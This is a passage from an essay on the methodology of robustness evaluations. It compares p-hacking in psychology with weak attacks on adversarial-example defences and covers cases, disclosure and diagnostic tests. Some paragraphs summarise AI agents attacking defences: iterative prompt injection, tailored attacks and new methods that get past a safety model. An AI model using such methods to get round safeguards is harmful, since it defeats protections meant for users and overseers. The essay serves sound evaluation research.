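There is also a limit to how far an experimenter can mislead a Bayesian by continuing to collect data. The results Fletcher reviews imply that, with ordinary priors, the experimenter has less than a 1 in 20 chance of ever making a hypothesis 20 times as probable as it was at the start. But weakly misleading evidence is easy to get. In another of the fly examples, the researcher stops as soon as the data favour a 60% share of white eyes over 50%, or after seven flies. If the true share is 50%, the data will end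 up favouring 60% about 73% of the time, compared with half the time if the researcher catches only one fly. Fletcher argues that such differences in reliability should affect how much the data count.

How well Bayesian methods handle optional stopping also depends on their assumptions. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) distinguishes three meanings of the claim that they can handle it. The paper proves versions of all three, but concludes that performance in practice depends heavily on the model, the prior and the purpose of the analysis. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) adds that full protection requires a prior that adequately represents the researcher's beliefs, while most Bayesians use convenient defaults. The failed-search model is open to the same criticism because its starting probability and its values of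 *h* are guesses. One poor guess about *h* turned 73% into 36%.

The frequentist objection is weak when researchers can check every success and report every attempt. Searching until an attack works cannot break a robust defence. A frequentist will also want to know how often the search would miss an existing break. For 50 units with *h* = 0.05, that is 0.95^50, or 7.7%, and the Bayesian calculation uses the same number. Stopping after one failed unit is a much weaker test, but readers can see that if they know the number of units. In contrast, readers can't tell from a p-value of 0.048 alone whether a psychologist stopped as planned or kept going until the result was significant.

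Stopping rules matter much more when the results are noisy. An author who keeps adding test images until the measured accuracy passes a target is doing ordinary optional stopping, and the reported accuracy will tend to be too high. An attacker who stops at the first success reported by an unreliable judge will tend to make the model look less robust than it is.

They also matter when an author leaves out part of the search. Suppose an author attacks a defence for up to ten units, changes the design if it breaks, and starts again until a version survives. With *h* = 0.05 and independent results, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the first three versions will survive, even if every version is breakable. The author can truthfully report that the final version withstood ten units of attack. That version has at least an 84% chance of being breakable, and probably more, because the earlier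 failures suggest that the whole approach is weak. Readers who hear only about the final version cannot take those failures into account.

### The cost of another attempt

Stopping early looks more suspicious when further evidence would have been quick and cheap to get, and AI agents have recently made some attacks very cheap. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the code for 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from real research projects and the rest from a course for students. In an early version of the study, they put the cost at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. They counted a defence as broken if the attack reduced its accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images.

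The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the course's defences but only 37% of those from real projects. These were models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. Still, the 37% shows how little a low-effort failed search may reveal. If 90 of every 100 such defences are breakable and the agents break 37, then 63 survive, of which 53 are breakable. A defence that survives therefore has an 84% chance of being breakable, the same as after ten failed units in the earlier model.

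Some of the agents' failures had nothing to do with robustness. In the early version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a common software library, and they spent most of their time calling functions that version didn't have. For those defences *h* was close to zero, and a bigger budget spent the same way would have added almost no evidence.

Attacks on language models can also take little time. *PIArena* (2026) tested an automated prompt injection attack that revises its instructions after each failure. Against seven published defences, it needed an average of 1.0 to 4.6 rounds per test case, depending on the defence, and each case took about eight seconds. An evaluation limited to one round would have made the defence that needed the most rounds look stronger than it was. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants studied the code of three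 recent defences and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

A better attack can also succeed more often without using more compute. *Claudini* gave AI agents a library of more than 30 existing attack methods and had them develop new ones. Each method was tested with the same fixed amount of compute. Against one safety model, the best new method succeeded on up to 80% of dangerous requests, compared with less than 50% for the existing methods. In the failed-search model, the agents raised *h* without changing the number of units.

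## Intent, negligence and disclosure

An author may publish the result of a weak attack out of dishonesty, or because they don't know a stronger one. The reported robustness is equally wrong in both cases, but the dishonest author is more to blame, and a remedy that works in one case may have no effect in the other.

Fraud is inventing or falsifying results. Knowing selection is leaving out results that the researcher knows would weaken the claim. Negligence is omitting a check that a competent researcher would run, and honest error is a mistake made despite reasonable care.

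| | Psychology | Defences against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Inventing the data | Reporting an accuracy that nobody measured |
| Knowing selection | Running three conditions and dropping the one that spoils the result | Running ten attacks and leaving out the two that worked |
| Negligence | Including people who do not meet the study's own entry rules | Publishing an accuracy that the threat model makes impossible |
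| Honest error | Choosing a reasonable analysis without realising that the data prompted the choice | Making a subtle mistake when rebuilding someone else's defence |

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, invented data for many published studies. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) think the discovery of his fraud helped their 2011 paper find readers. They had written it because they no longer believed many published findings, though they did not think anyone had made those findings up.

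Knowingly reporting only the favourable results is more serious in a defence paper than in a psychology paper. A psychologist who drops a nonsignificant analysis doesn't know that the effect is absent, and may sincerely think the remaining analysis is the right one. Suppose a researcher runs two valid attacks on their own defence, which leave accuracies of 60% and 10%, and reports only the 60%. The researcher has the adversarial examples and knows that robust accuracy on those images is at most 10%, so presenting the model as 60% robust is very close to fraud.

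Negligence and honest error are harder to tell apart. One of the seven defences that Athalye's group broke in 2018 randomly switches off parts of a network. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Carlini (2020) accepts sole responsibility for rebuilding it incorrectly. The original attack failed on the correct version, although a slightly different one reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Carlini adds that the mistake should have been noticed when the rebuilt network needed a different setting from the one in the defence paper. Whether this was negligence depends on how many researchers would have noticed that warning sign.

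Other questionable practices in machine learning also vary in how deliberate they must be. Leech and colleagues' list includes training a model on data that contains the test questions, which can easily happen by accident when the data come from the internet. Trying ten random starting points and reporting only the best is always deliberate. An author who tunes a competitor's method too little may or may not have noticed.

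### What psychologists admit

In 2011, Simmons and colleagues attributed p-hacking to uncertainty about how best to analyse the data and the wish for a significant result, not to malicious intent. Someone who faces several defensible choices and wants one outcome can honestly come to believe that the choice producing it is correct. In a later article, they recall that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. Simulations convinced Simmons and colleagues that this practice, which people had thought was wrong in the way jaywalking is, was more like robbing a bank.

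*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) provides the best-known evidence on how common such practices were. The researchers emailed an anonymous survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities, and 2,155 responded. To encourage honesty, the researchers promised some respondents a donation to charity that would grow with the truthfulness of their answers, as estimated by a scoring formula. Respondents who admitted to a practice also rated whether they had been justified, from 0 (no) to 2 (yes).

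| Practice | Admitted it, no incentive | Admitted it, with incentive | Average rating by those who admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% | 1.84 |
| Checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data | 55.9% | 58.0% | 1.79 |
| Reporting only studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 1.66 |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38.2% | 43.4% | 1.61 |
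| Leaving out some conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% | 1.77 |
| Stopping early because the result was the one wanted | 15.6% | 22.5% | 1.76 |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.16 |

Very few psychologists admitted to fraud, and those who did rarely defended it. Most admitted to something milder. Among respondents in the incentive group who finished the survey, 94% admitted to at least one of the ten practices on the full list.

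An admission does not always imply wrongdoing. John and colleagues note that leaving out a measure can be reasonable if another measure of the same thing gave the same result. A "yes" may also refer to a single occasion. In a smaller survey of 133 people at a conference, 64% of the admissions that included a frequency were "once or twice".

In a follow-up, 504 psychologists rated the same practices in general, whether or not they had engaged in them. The average ratings for different branches of psychology ranged from 0.52 to 0.73, far below the 1.70 that people had given their own conduct. Part of this gap probably arises because people who consider a practice acceptable are more likely to engage in it. But the ratings also fit the account by Simmons and colleagues, in which researchers find good reasons for choices that they would distrust in someone else's paper.

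### When a single analysis is enough

Some psychologists accused of p-hacking truthfully reply that they ran only one analysis. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that this is no defence if they chose the analysis after seeing the data.

Suppose a treatment has no effect. A researcher plots the results for equal numbers of men and women, sees a bigger difference among the women and tests only them. The researcher has run one test, but would have tested the men if the difference among them had been bigger. If the two groups are equally variable, the bigger difference always has the smaller p-value, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. Testing both groups and reporting the smaller p-value gives the same rate.

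Gelman and Loken write the result of such a test as *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), where *y* is the data and *φ* is the set of choices made in analysing it, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. In a preregistered study, researchers fix *φ* before anyone sees *y*. In what Gelman and Loken call the garden of forking paths, *φ* depends on *y*, but each choice seems to follow from the theory, so it never feels like a choice to the researcher.

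One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study which reported that women were three times more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The study combined the two colours, but a difference in only one of them would also have fit the theory. It defined peak fertility as days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle and compared those days with all others. A similar study of women's voting intentions, published in the same journal that year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. The researchers who ran the clothing study replied that they had set out to test a specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that a single scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical tests.

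The same study also contains a more ordinary lapse. According to Gelman and Loken, 9 of the 24 women in one sample stayed in the analysis despite not meeting its rule about menstrual cycle timing, and a sample meant for women under 40 included some as old as 47. A competent researcher would normally check a sample against its own entry rules.

Gelman and Loken concede that it may seem unfair to criticise people for what they would have done with other data. But they answer that a p-value is a statement about other data, so anyone who relies on one must accept such criticism. They also regret the spread of the term "p-hacking", because it suggests a conscious search and lets researchers who made no such search feel safe. FORRT's glossary entry *Garden of forking paths* makes the same distinction, treating p-hacking as intentional and forking paths as unintentional but potentially the same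 in effect. Researchers can, however, search intentionally without intending to deceive. Most of the psychologists who told John and colleagues that they had checked for significance before collecting more data thought they had done nothing wrong.

A psychologist should choose the analysis before seeing the data, but someone designing an adaptive attack has to study the defence first. An adversarial example found this way is just as real as one found without studying the defence.

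### Why authors run weak attacks

No survey like the one by John and colleagues is available for people who build defences, so the evidence about their intentions comes mostly from those who attack their work. In his 2020 essay *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini says he does not believe that anyone deliberately does a bad evaluation to avoid rejection. Strong attacks take time to develop, reviewers don't insist on them, and a successful one would only get the paper rejected. An author with a deadline will naturally spend the time on something else.

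Carlini also noticed that the papers whose defences he and his colleagues had just broken argued at length that those defences did more than make the gradient useless. In every case, the defences did only that. The authors evidently knew about this kind of failure and believed they had avoided it, which suggests misjudgement more than indifference. It also means they cannot easily claim ignorance of the problem.

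The essay assigns some of the responsibility to the review system. Each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 papers on defences, and too few reviewers knew how to judge an evaluation. By chance, a few flawed papers would reach only reviewers who couldn't see the flaws. Reviewers also tended to reject papers with modest claims, such as protection against a limited kind of attacker, which encouraged authors to claim too much.

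### The defence at the 2024 security symposium

Sabre, a defence from the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, supposedly kept over 60% accuracy even when an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square. Two earlier papers had explained why no model can beat random guessing in that setting.

The paper's second impossible result was 83% accuracy on unaltered images but 94% on images under attack. Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because an attacker may always leave an image unaltered. According to Carlini, the authors explained that the defence removes noise from its inputs, which improves accuracy. Carlini answered that an "attack" that leaves every image alone would then be stronger than the paper's attacks, since it would reduce accuracy to 83%.

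The conference that published Sabre had published another such paper in 2023. That paper claimed that attacks on its defence succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 1 is already enough for an attacker to replace any image with any other.

Carlini traced Sabre's result to the evaluation code. When attacking the defence, the code replaced the true gradient of one processing step with an approximation. This helps when the true gradient is useless, but here the true gradient worked and the approximation did not. Changing one line to remove the approximation reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to 0%.

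When Carlini reported the bug, the authors replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and published a new version. It included a component, missing from the paper, that rounded the pixel values. They said they had left it out because it was not fundamental to the method and conference papers are short. Carlini objected that if Sabre was secure only with this component, the paper should have described it, and if the component was unnecessary, Sabre was insecure.

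The new version had the opposite bug. Rounding does make the gradient useless, so this time the attack needed the approximation, but the code omitted it. Carlini (2024) reports that a one-line change to add it brought the accuracy to "below baseline levels".

The authors then said that this version also needed an adjustment to work on a standard set of small colour photographs. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks asking for the code or a description, and appealed to the conference chairs, without success. He published his account on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. Later that month the authors supplied a third version, with about 300 lines of undocumented changes. When Carlini disabled one line during the attack, accuracy fell to 0% again.

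The account of the correspondence is Carlini's own, but his post includes the first two code changes, so readers can test them. He does not accuse the researchers of deceit, and guesses that people underestimate how hard it is to build a defence. The original bug could have been an honest error, but publishing the impossible accuracy is better described as negligence, because a competent researcher would have compared it with random guessing. The reviewers missed it too, and Carlini thinks they were either unable to do the job properly or too overworked.

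### Whether public guidance increases the blame

Weak attacks arguably became less excusable once researchers had published guidance on avoiding them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, tells authors to stop thinking like designers once the defence is finished and to try as hard as possible to show that it doesn't work. It calls an evaluation without such an attempt "fundamentally flawed". An author who skips a simple, widely known check can no longer say that nobody had thought of it. Readers also depend on the author, who knows the design best and can usually attack it with less effort than anyone else. Psychologists lost a similar excuse in 2011, when simulations showed how much their habits raised the false-positive rate.

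On the other hand, the same guide asks authors to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who will spend whatever time it takes to develop the best attack, which no author can match. A psychologist can avoid p-hacking completely by keeping to a plan, but a defence's author can work for a year and still miss the attack that matters. The guide says that its own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some defences probably satisfy every item and are still completely ineffective. If following the best available advice does not prevent the error, the error alone does not prove negligence. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language model defences in 2025, but they spent considerable resources on tuning and scaling up their attacks and also used human attackers, so many of those defences' authors may not have been negligent.

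Both arguments are right about some omissions. An author who never compares a figure with random guessing, or who runs an attack for a few steps without trying more, has neglected a check that would have taken an afternoon. An author who runs these checks and whose defense is later broken by a new kind of attack has been unlucky, or has attempted something too hard. Any author can still describe the result correctly, as accuracy under the attacks tried. An author who instead calls the model robust is responsible for that claim even if the attacks were good.

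The standard of competence also rises as attacks get easier. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues found that agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the defences from real research projects, while those based on the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. When automated attacks costing a few dollars can expose a flaw, leaving them out starts to look like negligence, which it would not have in 2018.

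### Disclosing analyses

Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure as the main cure for p-hacking. Their 2011 paper sets six requirements for authors:

1. Decide when to stop collecting data before starting, and report the rule.
2. Collect at least 20 observations per condition, or justify collecting fewer.
3. List every variable collected.
4. Report every condition, including failed ones.
5. If any observations are excluded, also give the results with them included.
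6. If an analysis adjusts for another variable, also give the results without the adjustment.

The rules work because a reader who knows how many analyses were run can discount the p-value accordingly. If a paper reports *p* = 0.04 and lists ten independent analyses, the probability that at least one would reach 0.04 by luck is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%. In practice the analyses overlap, which makes the calculation rougher, but a reader can distrust the full Beatles study without calculating anything. Simmons and colleagues thought that version would be almost impossible to publish.

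Simmons and colleagues also encourage authors to use the word "only", as in "participants reported only their age and gender". An author who could simply omit an inconvenient variable under the old rules would have to write a false sentence to hide it under the new ones. This turns knowing selection into fraud, which far fewer psychologists are willing to commit. Simmons and colleagues accept that the rules will not stop someone determined to deceive.

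Disclosure requirements also don't stop the researcher in the garden of forking paths, who ran one analysis and can truthfully report it as the only one. Listing the variables and conditions does at least show readers how many other analyses were possible. Recording the analysis plan before collecting the data addresses the problem more directly, and Simmons and colleagues have since come to strongly advocate it.

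Authors have also followed the rules selectively. By 2018, a few journals, including *Psychological Science*, required disclosure. In three leading journals, Simmons and colleagues looked at 23 articles that cited their recommendations, and only four claimed to follow all the disclosure rules. Authors most often cited the paper for its minimum of 20 observations, which Simmons and colleagues consider their least important rule. They now call that minimum "comically low", because a sample that small cannot reliably detect that men weigh more than women. Carlini and colleagues fear similar misuse of their checklist, and warn readers not to judge an evaluation by ticking off its items.

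### Disclosing attacks

A complete list of attacks is less useful than a complete list of analyses. Even if a paper fully describes five attacks, the robust accuracy it reports is only an upper bound, and readers cannot calculate how often an untried sixth attack would succeed.

Disclosure can still fix errors in how authors report the attacks they did run. If a paper gives the result of each attack on each image, readers can combine the results instead of relying on the figure for the strongest attack. Disclosure can also reveal that an evaluation failed without revealing the correct robust accuracy. Sabre's own graphs contained the impossible accuracies, so readers could tell that its evaluation had failed even without access to the code.

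Releasing the code and the trained model helps much more, because other people can then run the missing attacks. Carlini and colleagues call it one of the most useful ways to ensure that an evaluation is eventually correct. Release also helps catch attackers' mistakes. Carlini's error in rebuilding the 2018 defence came to light because both teams had published their code.

In 2011, Simmons and colleagues in psychology supported posting data and materials but rejected it as a solution to p-hacking. Readers would have to download the data and run their own analyses to learn, for example, that a result depended on adjusting for father's age. A journal that let authors leave a condition out of the article would presumably also let them leave it out of the data.

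Neither objection has much force for a defence against adversarial examples. Once one person finds an adversarial example, they can share it, so most readers don't have to search for one themselves. An author can hide an experimental condition by deleting it from a data file, but the only way to remove a model's adversarial examples is to make the model robust. Releasing the model therefore offers some protection even against fraud, because anyone can check the reported accuracy by rerunning the attack.

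This works only if the authors release the model they evaluated, as the 2019 guide asks, and keep it fixed. Each new version of Sabre was effectively a new defence, which the published paper did not describe and its reviewers had not seen. Somebody also has to carry out the attacks. Carlini thought in 2024 that hundreds or even thousands of people could break defences like Sabre, but he did not see people rushing to do so. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defence of this kind to appear at a leading security conference before he did.

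## Testing whether an attack was able to succeed

Before publishing a defence, researchers can test the attack they used to evaluate it. One way is a positive control, which checks that a test can detect something known to be present. A laboratory that screens blood for a virus also screens a sample that contains the virus, and distrusts the whole batch of results if that sample comes back negative. For an attack, the control is a model known to have adversarial examples. If the attack finds none there, its failure on the defended model is little evidence that the defence works.

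This is the nearest thing to a measurement of an attack's power, which researchers usually can't calculate.

### Quick checks

Carlini and colleagues recommend several easy checks. One is to remove the limit on how much the attack may change an image. Without the limit, an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so every image has an adversarial example and the attack should always succeed. If it doesn't, the researchers are applying it incorrectly.

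Another check is to run a new attack on a model that others have already broken, or on one built to be insecure, because it is easy to design an attack that never works. Authors can also remove the parts of their defence meant to provide security and attack what remains. If the stripped-down model still looks robust, some other component is probably obstructing the attack.

Other checks compare two attacks when one of them ought to do better.

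| What should happen | What it suggests if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| An attack with many steps beats one with a single step | The longer attack contains a mistake, or its steps are too large |
| The attack succeeds more often when it may change the image more | The attack is flawed, because every alteration allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed |
| An attack that uses the gradient beats one that sees only the model's outputs | The defence is making the gradient useless |
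| A directed attack beats random noise | The defence is misleading the directed attack |

For the last check, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random alterations per image. They also advise comparing attacks image by image.

Such a comparison can serve as a positive control. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, attack A broke 300, attack B broke 250, and together they broke 450, so 100 images fell to both. The 250 images that B broke certainly have adversarial examples, but A found one for only 40% of them. This doesn't show how often A would succeed on vulnerable images that B missed.

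Removing the limit makes the test much easier to pass. An attack that succeeds without it may still miss adversarial examples within the threat model, just as a few tosses can expose a heavily biased coin but miss a slightly biased one. A more demanding control would plant an adversarial example within the limit and check whether the attack finds it.

### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* does this with a procedure called the binarization test. Most image classifiers first turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer then turns the features into a label. The test leaves the features alone, so that the model still behaves much as it did, and replaces the final layer. For each image, the researchers usually follow these steps:

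1. Make 999 randomly altered copies inside the threat model's limit, and one copy at its edge, with every colour value changed by the full amount allowed.
2. Run the original and all the copies through the network and record their features.
3. Train a new final layer with only two possible answers, one for the edge copy and one for everything else. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
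4. Move the boundary between the two answers very close to the edge copy, so that few other alterations will cross it.
5. Run the authors' own attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.
6. Try a few hundred random alterations of the same image for comparison.

The edge copy is within the limit and is classified differently from the original, so at least one adversarial example exists. The attack's score is the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example, and the attack needs at least 0.95 to pass.

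Random search shows how hard the task is. If random alterations succeed nearly as often as the attack, passing the test says very little about the attack's strength. If the task is too hard, even a good attack will fail. The researchers recommend starting with the hardest version of the task and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search. Authors could make the test so easy that any attack would pass, but random search would then do well too, so readers can spot the problem if the paper reports both success rates.

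On one defence, the researchers compared attacks that left robust accuracies of 32%, 8% and 0.7%. As they made the test harder, the two weaker attacks' scores fell, while the strongest kept a perfect score. The planted examples alone were therefore enough to distinguish the attacks.

Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. For these defences, the researchers plant an example that the detector accepts. However, the detector may reject very little in this artificial task, so an attack could pass the test while ignoring the detector. The researchers therefore also require the attack to pass a second version, in which the detector rejects the planted example and the attack succeeds only if it triggers the detector.

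### Results on published defences

The researchers applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 scored below 0.95. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences.

One of the other two defences had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its attack scored only 0.04, meaning it missed the planted example for 96% of the images. The researchers found the cause in the code. Some of the network's layers rescale their inputs using averages calculated from data. These averages should stay fixed after training, but the evaluation let them change, which altered the model's behaviour during the attack. When the researchers held the averages constant and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75, its score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy dropped to 1% or less.

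The other unbroken defence used a detector, which its original attack did not target. That attack scored 0.26 on the ordinary version of the test and 0.63 on the reversed one. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, the attack worked, but the code used it to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. If the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could correct the mistake and make the model look more robust. The test can't reveal this bug because its two-answer classifier always labels the original image correctly.

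In the other, the test was too easy, because random alterations succeeded more than 75% of the time. The researchers could not make it harder by raising the number of copies inside the limit from 999 to 9,999. They think many more copies might have helped.

The test exposed 11 of 13 flawed evaluations. Stronger attacks had broken all 13 defences, so the sample can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust model.

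The researchers also tested the stronger attacks that had broken the 13 defences. Four of these attacks also failed the test, although they had greatly reduced the defences' accuracy. A low score suggests that a still stronger attack might break more of the images that survived. It doesn't cast doubt on the adversarial examples an attack has already found, since anyone can check those.

### Why passing is not enough

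Researchers can calculate a significance test's power to detect an effect of a given size. The binarization test measures how often an attack finds one kind of artificial adversarial example. That rate equals the attack's power to find natural adversarial examples only if both kinds are equally hard to find, and nobody knows whether they are.

Planted examples may be easier to find than adversarial examples for the original model, because the new final layer has two possible answers instead of ten, and replacing the old layer may remove something that was obstructing the attack. Very large or very small outputs can make a weak attack fail, so the researchers rescale the new layer's outputs to match the original range, but they can't reproduce every such obstacle. Planted examples could instead be harder to find, because the test deliberately leaves few alterations that count as a success.

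Suppose an attack breaks 300 of 1,000 images and scores 0.95 on the test. If it also finds 95% of natural adversarial examples, about 316 images are breakable and robust accuracy is 68%, close to the measured 70%. But if it finds only half of them, 600 images are breakable and robust accuracy is 40%. A score of 0.95 is compatible with both, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a high measured accuracy.

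The test also needs changes for models with a different kind of final layer, and a suitable version may be impossible for some models. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* asks researchers who propose unusual defences to develop their own version of the test. They then choose both the attack and the control, and could choose a control that is too easy.

### Diagnosing a failed attack

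A low score shows that an attack is weak, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six kinds of failure and, for each, a warning sign that a program can check for.

| Failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or calculating it produces an error |
| Erratic model | The model's error differs by at least 10% on average among 100 points very close to the image |
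| Discarded success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later version that doesn't fool the model |
| Stopping too early | At least 1% of the attack's total progress came in its last ten steps |
| Wrong target | The altered image fools a stand-in for the defended model, but not the model itself |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the alteration |

A bug in the four most widely used attack libraries caused successful attacks to be discarded. A common attack returned the last version of the image it had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. This happened for 23% of the images in the original evaluation of one defence. Fixing the bug, running the attack for longer and averaging out the model's erratic behaviour reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 67% to 9%.

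Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each. They already knew that six had been evaluated incorrectly, and added the seventh to see whether the indicators also work on a defence with a detector. Every defence triggered at least one warning. Accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks, and between 0% and 9% under the repaired ones. One of the seven was the ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0% by attacking it for longer and in different ways. The indicators flagged its original ten-step attack as having stopped too early on every image.

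The indicators triggered no warnings for an undefended model, with an accuracy of 0%, or for an adversarially trained one, with 48%. Two models are too few to show how often the indicators raise false alarms. The seven defences were also a fairly easy test, because earlier studies had shown that six of the original evaluations were wrong. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

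### Unreliable attack software

Many authors use attacks from shared software libraries, and two implementations of the same attack can differ greatly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing each implementation 2,000 passes through the model per image. It recorded the smallest alteration with which each implementation fooled the model, and compared the results with the best that any implementation achieved. An implementation that always matched the best would score 100%.

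For one attack, the original code scored 90.9% and the version in a popular library scored 26%. The library's version started the search from five random points by default, instead of one, and used up its budget before it could look for smaller alterations. Extra starting points normally make an attack stronger, so the gap might be much smaller with a larger budget. But a researcher who kept the default and the tight budget would unknowingly run a weak attack.

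An attack's original code is sometimes worse than a rewrite. On a set of larger photographs, the same attack scored 36% and 39% under two kinds of limit with its original code, and 96% and 97% with rewritten code. The two versions measured the model's error differently. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a shorter account of this work, concludes that researchers should audit an attack's code before relying on it.

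A high score doesn't guarantee that an attack is strong either, because the score is relative to the other attacks in the collection. If every attack missed the same adversarial examples, one could score 100% and still be weak. An attack that did well on these nine models may also fail against a new defence, so authors still need a positive control on the model they are defending.

### What p-values can reveal about p-hacking

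Most of these checks require the attack's code and the model, but published results alone can sometimes show signs of p-hacking. *P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) looks for these signs in the distribution of significant p-values across a set of studies.

If there is no effect and nobody has p-hacked, every p-value is equally likely, so one-fifth of the significant ones should fall below 0.01 and one-fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. If there is a real effect, small p-values are more common than large ones. Studies with 79% power produce about 18 p-values below 0.01 for every one between 0.04 and 0.05, and those with 46% power produce about six. P-hackers usually stop as soon as they reach significance, so their p-values tend to collect just below 0.05.

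Simonsohn and colleagues compared two sets of 20 studies from a leading psychology journal. The first set contained randomised experiments that reported results only after adjusting for another variable, as the Beatles experiment did with father's age. The p-values in this set clustered towards 0.05. The second set contained studies with no obvious signs of p-hacking. Small p-values were more common there, which suggests that at least some of the effects were real. However, the pattern resembled that of studies with only 33% power.

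This method doesn't detect every kind of p-hacking. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses and reports the smallest p-value, about 28% of the significant results will be below 0.01 and only 13% between 0.04 and 0.05. The distribution is then skewed slightly toward small p-values, the same direction as for a real effect.

Statisticians also dispute the formal tests based on p-curve. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend against using them. They show that strengthening the evidence in one study can weaken the overall result, and that a single p-value very close to 0.05 can have an extreme influence on it. They also surveyed papers that used a later version of the method. About 84% of the analyses favoured a real effect, and only 4% concluded that the evidence was lacking.

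Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepts that these problems can occur but argues that they rarely matter. When he lowered every p-value in simulated sets of studies by 0.001, the overall evidence became weaker in at most 2.8% of simulations. Adding a p-value of 0.04988 reduced the method's power by 0.1% to 5%. These results are reassuring only for typical sets of studies. Switching to the rival z-curve method may not help, because Erik (2026), in *concerns about the z curve method*, believes it has similar problems. The dispute is mostly about the tests, and both sides accept that real effects tend to produce small p-values.

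### Whether weak attacks leave a similar trace

P-curve can't assess nonsignificant results, so it would not work on claims that an attack found nothing. An equivalent for robust accuracy would also need a baseline showing how results are distributed when the attacks are adequate. P-values have a known distribution when there is no effect, but there is no comparable baseline for robust accuracy. If ten papers report figures near 60%, the defences may really be that robust, or the papers may all have used the same weak attack.

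Robustness evaluations also have no fixed threshold like 0.05. Authors want to beat the best previous defence, so published figures might cluster just above the previous record. But that could happen even if every evaluation were sound, because journals and conferences prefer improvements. A weak attack also requires no search for a favourable result, so it need not leave the pattern that comes from stopping at the first success.

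A single paper can still contain figures that can't all be right. Sabre's accuracy was higher under attack than on unaltered images, which is impossible in a valid evaluation. Other claims conflict with facts about the images themselves. Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from a handwritten digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. An attacker can always turn one digit into the other, so a claim that fooling a model typically takes a larger change must be false.

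Other results can be signs of a weak attack but don't prove it. A paper may report that random noise fooled the model on more images than a directed attack did, or that a one-step attack did better than a 100-step one. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, automates a version of this check. According to Pintor and colleagues, it flags a model if an attack that sees only the model's outputs lowers accuracy more than the attacks that use the gradient. They warn that this check will miss some flawed evaluations, because attacks without the gradient find adversarial examples less easily and need more computation.

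These inconsistencies can discredit a single paper, whereas p-curve needs a set of studies and can't identify which of them are sound. But readers can see the inconsistencies only if the authors publish the results of several attacks. An author who finds that random noise beats their main attack can omit that result, and the remaining figures will look consistent.

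## Error rates, corrections and advance commitment

A paper's figures can be consistent even if its results were p-hacked or its attacks were weak. So as well as looking for errors afterwards, statisticians correct results for the number of tests and ask researchers to commit to a plan in advance. These tools depend on information that researchers may not have about attacks, such as how many tests there were or where the data came from.

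### Correcting for the number of tests

A researcher who runs 20 tests can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Each test then needs a p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less. If every null hypothesis is true, the chance of any false positive is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%, even when the tests share data, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. The correction also lowers power. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold has only about 41% at 0.0025.

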